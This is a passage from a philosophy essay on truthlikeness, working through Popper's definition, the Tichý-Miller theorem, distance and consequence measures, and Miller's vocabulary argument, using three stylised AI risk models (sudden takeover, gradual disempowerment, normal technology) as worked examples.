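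Popper also distinguished truthlikeness from corroboration, which a theory gains by surviving attempts to refute it. Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, points out that corroboration changes over time, since a theory that passes every test today may fail one tomorrow, while truthlikeness does not change. This matters for risk models that are untestable for now, because two models could have passed the same tests so far and one could already be much closer to the truth.

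Popper's definition, published in 1963, uses the consequences of a theory, meaning everything that must be true if the theory is. A true theory has only true consequences. A false theory has both kinds. "There are 9 planets" implies that there are more than 5, which is true, and that the number is odd, which is false. On Popper's definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

1. every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A,
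2. every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B, and
3. A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

To be closer to the truth than B under Popper's definition, A must get everything right that B gets right, make no mistake that B avoids, and do better somewhere. This is intuitive, and it works well for true theories. "Between 7 and 9 planets" ranks above "0 or more planets" because everything that follows from the second also follows from the first. Among true theories, the complete truth ranks highest and empty statements rank lowest.

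### The Tichý-Miller theorem

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the definition fails for false theories, the case Popper needed it for. Under the definition, a false theory A can't be closer to the truth than any theory B. The proof below follows Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, and uses only the logic of "and" and "if".

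To rank closer to the truth than B, theory A must do better in one of the two ways in the third condition. Suppose first that A has a true consequence, t, that B lacks.

1. Since A is false, it has at least one false consequence. Call it f.
2. Both t and f follow from A, so "t and f" follows from A.
3. "t and f" is false, because f is false.
4. "t and f" does not follow from B. If it did, t would follow from B as well, and we assumed that it doesn't.

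So A makes a mistake that B avoids, which breaks the second condition.

Now suppose instead that B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks. Let f again be any false consequence of A.

1. "If f then g" is true. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, and here the first part is false.
2. "If f then g" follows from B, because g follows from B.
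3. It does not follow from A. If it did, A would imply both f and "if f then g", and so it would imply g, which we assumed it doesn't.

So B gets something right that A misses, which breaks the first condition. A has no other way to win.

In the three-trait example, suppose that capability rises abruptly and AI systems acquire and act on unintended goals, but people keep control. All three risk models are then false. But sudden takeover is clearly closer to the truth than gradual disempowerment, because it is wrong only about control, while gradual disempowerment is wrong about all three traits.

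But "capability rises abruptly and people permanently lose control" is false, and it follows from sudden takeover but not from gradual disempowerment. On Popper's definition, that one extra falsehood prevents sudden takeover from counting as closer to the truth. The second half of the proof uses the statement "if people permanently lose control, capability does not rise abruptly", which is true in this example because people don't lose control. It follows from gradual disempowerment but not from sudden takeover. Oddly, then, gradual disempowerment gets credit for a truth that follows from its error about how fast capability rises.

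The planet example shows the same failure more quickly. "There are exactly 9 planets" is a false consequence of itself, and it doesn't follow from "there are exactly 9 billion planets". So under Popper's definition, 9 can't be closer to the truth than 9 billion.

*What is Wrong with Verisimilitude* shows that, under Popper's definition, one theory can be closer to the truth than another only if the closer theory contains no false sentences. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) slightly overstates the theorem by saying the relation cannot hold if either theory is false, since a true theory can still be closer to the truth than a false one. In the example, someone could get closer to the truth than sudden takeover by keeping its claims about capability and goals and dropping the one about control, but not by making a smaller mistake about anything.

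The definition also never ranks a false theory above an empty truth such as "people will either lose control or keep it", because every false theory has some false consequences and the empty truth has none. Even a scenario with a hundred correct predictions and one wrong date would not rank above that uninformative statement.

### Counting only the true consequences

Popper was tempted to ignore the false consequences, since they seem to cause the problem. Under this revised definition, A is closer to the truth than B if A has all of B's true consequences and at least one more.

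Under the revised definition, one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, but only if it is logically stronger, meaning that it implies everything the other does and more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese", which would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Philosophers call this the child's play objection, because we could improve any theory we know to be false just by adding an arbitrary claim to it.

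The reason is again a conditional whose "if" clause is false. If people never in fact lose control, then adding to the Texas scenario that the AI system's first act is to ban chess gives it a new consequence: "if people have permanently lost control by 2034, the system's first act is to ban chess." This is true because people have not lost control, and it didn't follow from the original scenario. So the longer scenario counts as closer to the truth, and adding a ban on draughts would make it count as closer still.

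With three traits, we can measure this effect by counting claims. A claim can allow or exclude each of the eight combinations, so there are 2^8 = 256 claims. One claim follows from another if it allows every combination that the other allows. The table again assumes the correct answers are yes for abrupt capability, yes for unintended goals and no for loss of control.

| Claim | Traits right | Traits wrong | True consequences | False consequences |
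|---|---|---|---|---|
| People permanently lose control | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, and capability does not rise abruptly | 0 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Gradual disempowerment (no, no, yes) | 0 | 3 | 64 | 64 |
| Sudden takeover (yes, yes, yes) | 2 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

The first row is the strict reading of gradual disempowerment, which leaves two cells blank. Filling both in with wrong answers raises the number of true consequences from 8 to 64. Filling both in with right answers turns the claim into sudden takeover and also raises the number to 64. For a false model, the count depends on how many cells are filled in, not on whether the added answers are correct.

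The revised definition does not rank complete models against each other. None of the three risk models is logically stronger than another, so each has some true consequences that the others lack. Counting consequences doesn't help, since normal technology also has 64 true and 64 false ones. Subtracting the number of false consequences from the number of true ones gives zero for every false claim in the table.

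The revised definition ranks a self-contradictory scenario highest, as close to the truth as the complete truth is, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, including every truth.

This would be a bad way to judge AI forecasts. Suppose two people wrongly predict a takeover by 2030, one in a sentence and the other in a 70-page story that includes the same prediction. The story would count as closer to the truth even if all its other details were wrong. Ranking the forecasts by probability has the opposite bias, because the single sentence would rank higher even if the rest of the story turned out to be right.

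Popper also proposed numerical versions of his definition, but Oddie (1996), in *Truthlikeness*, argues that the problem affects any measure that depends only on whether a theory is true and how much it claims. Such a measure can rank false theories only by how much they claim. A sensible measure would have to allow added claims to move a false theory either closer to the truth or further from it. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, "it is cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "it is cold", and "it is cold, dry and still" is further away.

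### Can we manage without a definition?

In the 1982 introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) wrote that he had accepted the criticism of his definition "within minutes" and wondered why he had not seen the mistake himself. But he denied that it damaged his theory of knowledge, because people can talk sensibly about closeness to the truth without defining it. Copernicus's circular orbits around the sun were closer to the truth than a motionless Earth, and Kepler's ellipses were closer still. He also thought Mendel's ideas about heredity were closer to the truth than Darwin's.

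Mapping Ignorance calls this reaction disappointing. Johansson is more sympathetic, and argues in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) that an informal comparison is enough to make sense of the history of science.

They may be right about Kepler. We can see that he improved on Copernicus because we now know a great deal about how planets move. Informal judgement is much less reliable for risk models, because people who disagree about the future would probably also disagree about which mistakes are serious. AI systems might, for example, slowly take over most decisions while people keep a veto that they almost never use, and nobody dies. A defender of normal technology could point to the veto, and a defender of gradual disempowerment could point to how rarely anyone uses it. Each could sincerely say their own model was nearly right.

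Another response is to ask less of Popper's definition. In *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, Fine (2019) defends it as a "structural or Pareto criterion". A Pareto criterion ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. It often ranks neither option above the other, which need not be a fault. But it is useful for comparing false models only if we choose the respects sensibly. If every consequence counts as a separate respect, the theorem shows that no false model ranks above another.

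Most people object that the sentences used in the proof shouldn't count. It seems unfair to mark sudden takeover down for being wrong about control, and then mark it down again for joining that claim by "and" to its correct claim about capability, which has already earned it credit. Several philosophers have therefore kept Popper's idea but restricted it to relevant consequences. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (2018) describes a simple version that counts only basic claims, which here means a yes or no on a single trait. Sudden takeover then gets two traits right that gradual disempowerment gets wrong, and makes no mistake that gradual disempowerment avoids, so it counts as closer to the truth.

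This version still can't rank sudden takeover against normal technology in the same example, because each is right about something the other isn't. Sudden takeover is right about capability and goals, and normal technology is right about control. The definition also gives no credit for a true claim such as "either capability rises abruptly or people keep control", which rules something out but doesn't settle any single trait. To compare models like these, we have to decide how much each mistake counts, and distance-based measures are an attempt to do that.

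## How can a model's distance from the truth be measured?

Popper's definition considered only what follows from a theory and which of those consequences are true. *Approaching probabilistic laws* (Niiniluoto, 2021) takes the definition's failure to show that philosophers also needed a notion of similarity. Ilkka Niiniluoto, Pavel Tichý, Risto Hilpinen and Graham Oddie helped develop what became the likeness approach. On this approach, a theory is close to the truth if the possibilities it allows are similar to the way things actually are.

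### Counting the traits a model gets wrong

The simplest way to compare two complete descriptions is to count the traits on which they differ. Tichý did this in 1974 for weather that is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. We can picture the eight combinations as the corners of a cube, with each edge joining two corners that differ in one trait. The distance between two combinations is the number of edges on the shortest path between them.

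To do the same for the AI example, we need a truth to measure from. Nobody knows the truth, so suppose, purely for illustration, that capability rises gradually, AI systems acquire and act on unintended goals, and people permanently lose control. In the order S, G, C, the truth is "no, yes, yes". None of the three risk models matches it:

- Sudden takeover (yes, yes, yes) is wrong only about S, so its distance is 1.
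- Gradual disempowerment (no, no, yes) is wrong only about G, so its distance is also 1.
- Normal technology (no, no, no) is wrong about G and C, so its distance is 2.

So we can rank false models, which Popper's definition could not do. The tie between sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment is less satisfying, because it depends on treating a mistake about speed as equal to a mistake about goals. If mistakes about goals counted double, gradual disempowerment's distance would rise to 2 and normal technology's to 3, while sudden takeover's would stay at 1. The method doesn't determine the weights, but someone choosing precautions might reasonably give most weight to the mistakes that would lead them to choose the wrong precautions.

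Full-length risk models also contain numbers, such as dates and growth rates. Schurz (2021), in *Probabilistic truthlikeness, content elements, and meta-inductive probability optimization*, argues that the most natural distance for quantities like length or mass is the plain difference between the claimed value and the true one. If a model predicts loss of control in 2035 and it happens in 2038, the model is off by three years. To combine this with the count of traits, we would have to decide how many years of error are as bad as one wrong trait.

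A small numerical mistake can also have large effects, an objection that Schurz attributes to Weston and Liu. Suppose a model predicts that some capability will double every five months, when it really doubles every four. The doubling time is off by only a month, but after five years the model predicts 12 doublings instead of 15, so its estimate is too low by a factor of eight. Schurz replies that we should split a theory into its elementary claims and measure each one. The estimate for five years' time would then count as a separate, much larger mistake.

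Weston and Liu also compare two false theories about how one quantity depends on another, when the true relation is a straight line. The first theory gives a straight line with the right slope but a badly wrong starting point. The second gives a jagged curve that stays numerically closer to the true line. They consider the first theory more truthlike, because it gets the form of the law right. Similarly, a risk model might describe the right mechanism with dates that are all 20 years too early, while a rival gets the dates nearly right by luck. Adding up the errors in the dates would rank the rival as closer to the truth.

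### Claims that leave some traits open

Many claims about AI are incomplete. "People permanently lose control, by whatever path" allows four of the eight combinations, which are at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the supposed truth. The problem of turning such a list into a single distance is called the extension problem.

Hilpinen looked only at the smallest and largest distances on the list. The smallest measures how close a claim is to being true, and it is 0 for every true claim. The largest reflects how informative the claim is, since a claim that rules out little will usually allow a possibility far from the truth. One claim is closer to the truth than another if neither of its distances is larger and at least one is smaller. On this definition, sudden takeover ranks above normal technology. But no false claim can rank above a true one, because a false claim's smallest distance is always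 more than 0. Sudden takeover therefore doesn't rank above "anything may happen", although it gets two of the three traits right.

Niiniluoto's early suggestion was to average the smallest and largest distances, which gives every claim a number and lets some false claims beat some true ones. Tichý and Oddie preferred to use every possibility the claim allows:

average distance = sum of the distances ÷ number of combinations allowed

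Niiniluoto later kept the smallest distance but combined it with the sum. In its simplest form, his min-sum measure is:

min-sum distance = (smallest distance + sum of the distances) ÷ 2

The sum grows whenever a claim allows another false possibility, and it grows more if that possibility is remote. It therefore penalises vagueness. Here are the results for the three risk models and two less specific claims:

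| Claim | Smallest distance | Sum | Average | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal technology | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| People permanently lose control, by whatever path | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Anything may happen | 0 | 12 | 1.5 | 6 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 1.3 as the average distance of "it is hot", the weather claim that corresponds to the fourth row. But the distances for that claim are 0, 1, 1 and 2, as in the fourth row, so the average is 1.

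A complete model allows only one combination, so it gets the same score on both measures. The two measures rank the last two rows differently. The empty claim that anything may happen is closer to the truth than the normal technology model on the average measure, but comes last by a wide margin on min-sum.

### Should a vague risk model score well?

For a claim that answers yes or no on some traits and leaves the others open, the average distance has a simple form:

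average distance = number of wrong answers + ½ × number of open traits

Answering an open question therefore improves the score by half a point if the answer is right and worsens it by half a point if it is wrong. Normal technology gives one right answer and two wrong ones, so it scores worse than a model that answers none of the questions. This scoring resembles an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers, and it seems fair.

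It also means that a theorist can guarantee a middling score by saying nothing. The claim "anything may happen" has an average distance of 1.5 whatever the truth is, while complete models range from 0 to 3. A cautious author could use this to avoid embarrassment, but the claim wouldn't help readers decide what to prepare for, even when it scored better than a detailed model.

Min-sum removes that incentive, but the simple version penalizes claims too heavily for leaving traits open. "People permanently lose control, by whatever path" is true in the example, yet it scores 2, the same as normal technology, which is wrong about whether people lose control. The penalty also grows very quickly with the number of traits. If we described the world by ten traits instead of three, the true claim that people lose control would leave nine open and score 1,152, while a complete model that was wrong about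 all ten would score only 10.

The simple version is also partly open to the child's play objection, that we can improve a false theory by adding anything to it. "People keep control" is false in the example and has a min-sum distance of 4.5. If we add the false claim that AI systems do not act on unintended goals, the distance falls to 3.5. If we also add the false claim that capability rises abruptly, it falls to 3. The average distance instead rises from 2 to 2.5 to 3, so it correctly counts each added mistake as making the theory worse.

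Niiniluoto's full measure is less extreme. It divides the sum by its largest possible value and gives separate weights to the sum and the smallest distance. If we also scale the smallest distance to run from 0 to 1 and use equal weights, "people permanently lose control" comes closest to the truth at 0.17. Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment follow, both at 0.21, then normal technology at 0.42 and "anything may happen" at 0.50. But the order depends on the weights, and "anything may happen" moves ahead of normal technology again if the sum has less than 0.8 times the weight of the smallest distance.

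So how we treat vagueness can matter as much as what a model gets right. Kulveit and colleagues, for instance, clearly commit only on C, and the "no" answers under S and G are an interpretation. Under the truth assumed here, one of those answers is right and the other is wrong. Including these two answers leaves the average distance at 1, lowers the simple min-sum distance from 2 to 1, and slightly worsens the score on Niiniluoto's full measure with equal weights.

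### Counting only the consequences that matter

The consequence approach keeps Popper's comparison of true and false consequences but counts only the relevant ones. Schurz leaves out statements that merely join two consequences with "and". He also leaves out those that weaken a consequence by adding an irrelevant alternative with "or", such as "the planets move in ellipses or the moon is green cheese".

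The difficulty is choosing relevant consequences that together still imply everything the original claim did. Answers on single traits are not enough for this, so Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner also allow "or" statements, such as "either capability rises abruptly or people lose control", as long as every part of the statement is needed. For a complete model, the relevant consequences are just its three answers.

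They then rank A at least as close to the truth as B if A's true relevant consequences imply all of B's true ones, and B's false ones imply all of A's false ones. On this definition, gradual disempowerment is closer to the supposed truth than normal technology, because both are right about S and wrong about G, but only gradual disempowerment is right about C. The definition cannot rank sudden takeover against either of them, because sudden takeover is wrong about S. The five claims in the table form ten pairs, and the definition ranks only two. In the other ranked pair, "people permanently lose control" is closer to the truth than "anything may happen".

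We need numbers to compare more claims, so Schurz and Weingartner later gave each relevant consequence a weight and added up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this works only if a theory has finitely many relevant consequences, and notes that the approach still needs to be extended from simple traits to the richer languages in which scientists state theories. Both this approach and the likeness approach also depend on which traits we treat as basic.

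*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, by Cevolani and Festa, uses partial information instead. Suppose all eight combinations are equally probable at first, so every trait has a 50% chance of being a yes. Learning that "either people lose control or capability rises gradually" leaves six combinations. People lose control in four of them, so the chance of losing control rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Cevolani and Festa double the difference, which gives the claim 1/3 of a point for information about C. It gets another 1/3 for S and nothing for G, because three of the six combinations have unintended goals. Dividing the total by the number of traits gives 2/9. A claim loses points in the same way when it makes a wrong answer more likely.

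On this measure, sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment and "people permanently lose control" all score 1/3. "Anything may happen" scores 0, and normal technology scores −1/3. This is the same order as on the average measure, and Cevolani and Festa prove that it always will be. If we rescale the average distance into a closeness between 0 and 1, then

their score = 2 × average closeness − 1

Tichý and Oddie started from similarity between possible worlds, while Cevolani and Festa started from Popper's true and false consequences, so their agreement is some reason to take the average measure seriously. It is not strong evidence that the measure is right, because both methods give equal weight to every combination a claim allows and treat the traits as equally important. The agreement shouldn't persuade someone who rejects either assumption.

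### No agreed way to choose

Schurz and Weingartner regard the extension problem as the main defect of the likeness approach. Even if everyone agreed on the distances between complete descriptions, there would be many ways to extend those distances to incomplete claims, and apparently no objective way to choose one.

We could try to choose a measure by first agreeing on general principles. Popper thought that a stronger true claim is always closer to the truth than a weaker true claim. Min-sum satisfies this principle and the average measure does not. In the example, the claim that people lose control or capability rises abruptly is true because people do lose control. Adding "or AI systems act on unintended goals" makes the claim weaker, but it is still true. The average distance is 1.5 for the stronger claim and about 1.43 for the weaker one, so the average measure counts the weaker claim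 as closer. On the weighted measure of Schurz and Weingartner, where higher scores are better, the stronger claim gets 1/6 and the weaker one 1/9, which agrees with Popper's principle.

The average measure may not be wrong here, because a stronger true claim can perhaps be further from the truth than a weaker one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Popper's principle using the 8 planets. "Between 10 and 20 planets" is false, and so is the stronger claim "exactly 20", which seems further from the truth. Adding "or exactly 8" to each claim makes both true, so Popper's principle would now rank the stronger one closer to the truth. It would be strange if the addition reversed the order, especially since adding "or exactly 9" instead would leave both claims false and presumably would not reverse it.

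This argument supports the average measure less than it first appears to. The average distance of "8, or between 10 and 20" is about 6.4. As we raise the lower end of the range, the average distance rises to 8.4 for "8, or between 17 and 20", but then falls to 6 for "8 or 20", so on this measure "8 or 20" is slightly closer to the truth than the original claim. If the Encyclopedia's judgement about these claims is correct, it counts against both Popper's principle and averaging.

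The people who designed the measures have conflicting intuitions about false claims. In the example, "people keep control" and the weaker "people keep control or capability rises abruptly" are both false. Cevolani and Festa consider the weaker claim closer to the truth because it gives less false information. Niiniluoto told them he disagreed, because the possibility closest to the truth is one mistake away under either claim. Weakening the claim therefore brings it no nearer to the truth and only makes it less informative. The average measure gives Cevolani and Festa's ranking, and the min-sum measure gives Niiniluoto's.

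These disputes stem from a disagreement about method. Tichý trusted judgements about particular cases and rejected measures that conflicted with them. Popper and David Miller, who helped refute Popper's definition, were suspicious of such judgements and put more trust in general principles. Niiniluoto wants to adjust both the judgements and the principles until they agree. This is sensible, but two people could do it carefully and still end up with different measures.

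The extension problem does not affect the ranking of complete models. For these, the average, min-sum and min-max measures all equal the number of mistakes or rise with it. So if we accept the coding of the three models and count each trait equally, normal technology is furthest from the supposed truth on all these measures. But published risk models usually leave some questions open.

### Can one ranking respect both content and likeness?

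Even finding a fair compromise between measures is difficult, as Zwart and Franssen (2007) show in *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude*. They start with two ways of ranking claims. On the content ranking, A does at least as well as B if every possibility A allows is either the truth or one that B also allows. On the likeness ranking, roughly, A does at least as well as B if A's closest possibilities to the truth are at least as close as B's closest, and A's furthest are no further away than B's furthest.

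The content and likeness rankings mostly agree about true claims but often conflict about false ones. In the example, both parts of "people keep control and AI systems do not act on unintended goals" are false. This claim ranks above "people keep control" alone on content because it rules out more possibilities, but below it on likeness because the best possibility it allows contains two mistakes instead of one.

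Zwart and Franssen treat content and likeness as two voters and borrow a theorem about voting from the economist Kenneth Arrow. They look for a rule that takes the two rankings and produces a single combined one, and they ask three things of it:

- If both rankings place A above B, the combined ranking must too.
- The order of A and B must depend only on how the two rankings order A and B, and not on any third claim.
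- Neither ranking may always get its way.

No rule meets all three conditions, although Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly. The theorem assumes that the voters could hold any combination of rankings, and Zwart and Franssen prove that some combinations of content and likeness rankings never occur. But enough combinations do occur for the same result to hold.

Part of the proof shows why we can't simply declare a tie whenever content and likeness conflict. Take three claims:

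- A: capability rises abruptly, AI systems do not act on unintended goals, and people keep control.
- B: either the true description is correct, or people keep control and AI systems do not act on unintended goals.
- D: people keep control.

A is wrong about everything but is the most specific, so the content ranking is A, B, D. The likeness ranking is B, D, A, because B allows the truth itself and D allows something only one mistake away from it. Content and likeness conflict over A and B, and also over A and D, so the rule ties each pair. Since B and D both tie with A, they must tie with each other. But both rankings place B above D, so the rule breaks the first condition. Zwart and Franssen check the remaining options and find that any consistent rule must always follow content or always follow likeness.

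One response is that there are two kinds of closeness to the truth, and we have to pick one. Zwart and Franssen find it more promising to combine them in a way that depends on the purpose. Popper had suggested, after his own definition failed, that the answer might depend on the problem at hand. Suppose a classroom has 21 students, all women. "There are 20 students" is closer to the truth than "there are 19 students". But someone who cares about the students' sex might rank "there are 19 students, all women" as closer than "there are 20 students, all men". Similarly, when comparing risk models, an insurer might care mostly about dates and a government mostly about who ends up in control.

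Using numbers does not avoid the problem. Zwart and Franssen state, without giving the proof, that if min-sum resolves every conflict of the same kind in the same way, it always agrees with the sum of distances, and therefore favors content. With other weights, it resolves similar conflicts differently. Niiniluoto's full measure with equal weights is inconsistent in this way in the AI example. "People keep control" has a distance of 0.50, and adding the false claim about goals raises it to 0.54, so the measure favors likeness. But claim A, which is wrong about everything, has a distance of 0.63, while the very weak falsehood "the true description is wrong somewhere" has a distance of 0.67, so the measure favors content.

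In *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem holds for possible-world-accounts but not for consequence-accounts*, Schurz and Weingartner (2010) reply that the conflict comes from defining content by possible worlds. They argue that this definition violates four of Popper's own intuitions about content. If we count relevant consequences instead, "people keep control" has one false consequence, and adding the false claim about goals gives it two. The addition brings no relevant truth, so the longer claim is further from the truth, which agrees with the likeness ranking. The reply works for this example, but the qualitative version of their approach avoids conflict partly by leaving most pairs of claims unranked.

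In *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude* (2013), Oddie objects that Zwart and Franssen's definitions of the two approaches don't fit the leading examples of either. He gives new definitions and proves that the content, consequence and likeness approaches are compatible, "but only just". Any account that combines what he calls the strong likeness approach with the demands of either content or consequences has the same defect as Popper's definition and makes truthlikeness trivial. Keeping only the demands of content avoids that result but leaves truthlikeness underdetermined.

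## Does the ranking survive a change of vocabulary?

To count a model's mistakes, we first have to decide what counts as one mistake. In 1974 David Miller argued that this decision can reverse a ranking, and that we can't make it by logic alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most powerful and influential argument against the whole likeness approach.

Miller took Tichý's three weather traits (hot, rainy and windy) and added two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Someone who knows whether the weather is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the new vocabulary distinguishes the same eight kinds of weather as the old one.

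Suppose it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. Then it is also Minnesotan and Arizonan, and three false forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | In the new vocabulary | Old mistakes | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 3 | 1 |

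The best forecast has become the worst, and neither vocabulary is logically more basic than the other. "Minnesotan" may seem like an artificial compound of two simpler ideas, but someone who grew up with the new words might think the same of "rainy", which can equally well be defined as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

A true forecast stays true however we phrase it, but a ranking by closeness to the truth can change with the vocabulary. This is a problem for people who want closeness to the truth to be as objective as truth. Physicists can state Newton's theory using different basic concepts and usually treat the versions as equivalent, so it would be odd if one were closer to the truth than another. Popper's definition avoided this problem because a theory has the same consequences in any vocabulary, but it couldn't rank false theories. Counting only the relevant consequences makes the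 ranking depend on vocabulary again, because a claim about a single trait in one vocabulary can become an "if and only if" claim in another.

### The same reversal with risk models

We can do the same to the three risk models. As before, suppose that capability rises gradually (not S), AI systems act on unintended goals (G) and people permanently lose control (C). Keep S, but replace the other two traits:

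- G*: S if and only if G.
- C*: S if and only if C.

G* means only that the answers to S and G match, though it may look like a theory about how speed affects goals. The same goes for C*.

| | S | G* | C* | Old distance | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed truth | no | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden takeover | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Gradual disempowerment | no | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
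| Normal technology | no | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |

Sudden takeover, which tied for closest to the truth in the original vocabulary, is wrong about all three traits in the new one. A model that is right about S makes the same number of mistakes in either vocabulary. If a model is wrong about S, each right answer on G or C becomes a wrong answer on G* or C*, and each wrong answer becomes a right one. Sudden takeover therefore moves further from the truth because it was right about goals and control, while a model that was wrong about all three original traits moves closer, from a distance of 3 to 1.

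Changing the vocabulary can change the ranking. There are 840 ways to arrange the eight combinations on the corners of a cube, and each corresponds to some set of three yes-or-no traits. We can choose an arrangement that puts the three risk models at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the truth in any order we like. In *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example*, Paris and Vencovska (2017) extend Miller's example to languages that describe the properties of individual things and the relations between them. They also work out exactly which rearrangements of the complete descriptions a translation can produce.

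### Ordinary weights can also change the order

We can get the new distances of 3, 1 and 2 in the original vocabulary by counting a mistake about S three times as much as a mistake about G or C. Someone who thinks that everything depends on how much warning people get might reasonably choose this weighting.

With weights s, g and c for the three traits, the distances are:

- Sudden takeover: s
- Gradual disempowerment: g
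- Normal technology: g + c

Sudden takeover is closest to the supposed truth if s is less than g, and furthest from it if s is more than g + c. But as long as all the weights are positive, normal technology always ranks below gradual disempowerment, because it contains the same error about goals and another one about control.

Weighting is a milder problem than vocabulary. People who disagree about the weights can still agree that a model is worse if it has all of another model's errors plus one more, but a change of vocabulary can reverse even that comparison. For example, the model that is wrong about all three traits has a distance of 5 when S counts triple, but only 1 in the vocabulary of S, G* and C*.

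### Are some traits more natural than others?

One reply to Miller is that some properties, such as "hot", are natural, meaning they mark real divisions in the world, while others, such as "Arizonan", are artificial groupings. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science would have to discover which properties are natural, and that our best guess would come from fundamental physics.

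This is a convincing reason to reject C*. An AI system that suddenly takes over and a slow technology that people keep under control both make C* true, but they have almost nothing else in common. We would not expect them to have the same causes or require the same precautions. But Armstrong's standard would also rule out "control" and "goal", since neither is likely to appear in fundamental physics. We need a weaker test, such as whether a trait helps explain why things happen. Barnes, another philosopher who tried to answer Miller, proposed judging scientific progress by approximate causal explanation, which he argued does not depend on the choice of language.

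Even if some traits are natural, we have to find out which ones before we can estimate a model's closeness to the truth, because the same fact can favour different models depending on which traits are natural. Suppose we learn only that people have permanently lost control. In the original vocabulary, gradual disempowerment is then closer to the truth than normal technology, whatever the truth about the other traits, because the two models differ only about control. In the new vocabulary, it is closer only if capability rose gradually. If capability rose abruptly, normal technology is closer, because it correctly predicts that C* is true.

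The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests looking for evidence of which properties are natural, perhaps whether they take part in genuine causal relations, and then averaging over the candidates. If we give the original traits an 80% chance of being the natural ones and the new traits 20%, the average distances are 1.4 for sudden takeover, 1 for gradual disempowerment and 2 for normal technology. Sudden takeover would fall behind normal technology only if the new traits had more than a 50% chance of being the natural ones. This is reassuring if we can confidently dismiss C*, but it's hard to say what evidence would show that "control" is natural.

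Two natural ways of describing the same thing can also give opposite rankings. Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, after one forecaster predicted two months and another predicted seven. The first is off by two months and the second by three, so the first seems closer. But if we count doublings per year, the true figure is 3 and the forecasts are 6 and about 1.7. The first is then off by 3 and the second by only about 1.3, so the second seems closer.

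### Do the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities?

Tichý, and later Oddie, denied that Miller had translated anything. In the original vocabulary, hot-rainy-windy and cold-rainy-windy are neighbours on the cube, because they differ in only one trait. Their supposed translations differ in all three, so they sit at opposite corners of the other cube. If a possibility's position relative to the others is part of what makes it that possibility, at least one of the translations must be wrong. On this view, a claim's distance from the truth never changes, and Miller has measured the distances of different claims.

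The logician Jiří Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated. A Farewell to Miller's Argument*, turns this into a dilemma. If "Minnesotan" just abbreviates "hot if and only if rainy", we should write it out in full and count mistakes about heat, rain and wind, which gives the original ranking. If "Minnesotan" is instead a basic concept, no definition connects it to rain, and we have no reason to treat the two descriptions as equivalent. Raclavský argues that Miller needs the definition for his translation but has to ignore it when he counts mistakes.

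But it is hard to believe that the two vocabularies describe different weather. When it is hot, rainy and windy, the air is just as hot and wet if we call it Minnesotan. Raclavský answers this objection in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*. He argues that possible worlds are ways of conceiving the physical world, not physical things, and so are relative to a system of concepts. He also holds that no such system is privileged. On this view, a claim's closeness to the truth depends on the claim, the truth and the system of concepts in which we state them.

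Miloš Taliga, who defended Miller, objected that this produces contradictory rankings and makes closeness to the truth less than objective. Raclavský answered that the contradiction disappears once we say which system each ranking uses, and that a measure with an extra input is as objective as any other. He seems right about the contradiction, since sudden takeover can consistently be at distance 1 in one vocabulary and distance 3 in another. But naming the system doesn't tell us which ranking to use, and nothing can if no system is privileged.

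Raclavský also compares Miller to someone who demands that a length have the same number in metres as in yards. The comparison doesn't quite work, because Miller's translation changes which theory is nearer the truth, whereas converting metres to yards never changes which of two objects is nearer. In *Not Much Has Changed. A Rejoinder to Raclavský* (2008), Miller complained that Raclavský's paper did not significantly advance the discussion, though he thought they were closer on questions of meaning than Raclavský supposed.

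The reply by Tichý and Oddie also has a serious drawback. Two groups of meteorologists could face the same weather with the same evidence, one using the old words and the other using the new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one group could come close to the truth while the other stayed very far from it, with no common standard for comparing them. If proponents of different risk models use different basic concepts, we might not be able to say which model is closer to the truth. To avoid this, we would have to say that some systems of concepts are better than others, which brings back the problem of finding the natural traits.

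### Choosing traits for a purpose

A more practical reply is that closeness to the truth is relative to a question, and that our reasons for asking the question determine which traits matter. Raclavský quotes Niiniluoto's 1978 view that degrees of truthlikeness "should be relativized to conceptual systems". Niiniluoto also treated the choice of system as partly pragmatic, which Raclavský found misleading.

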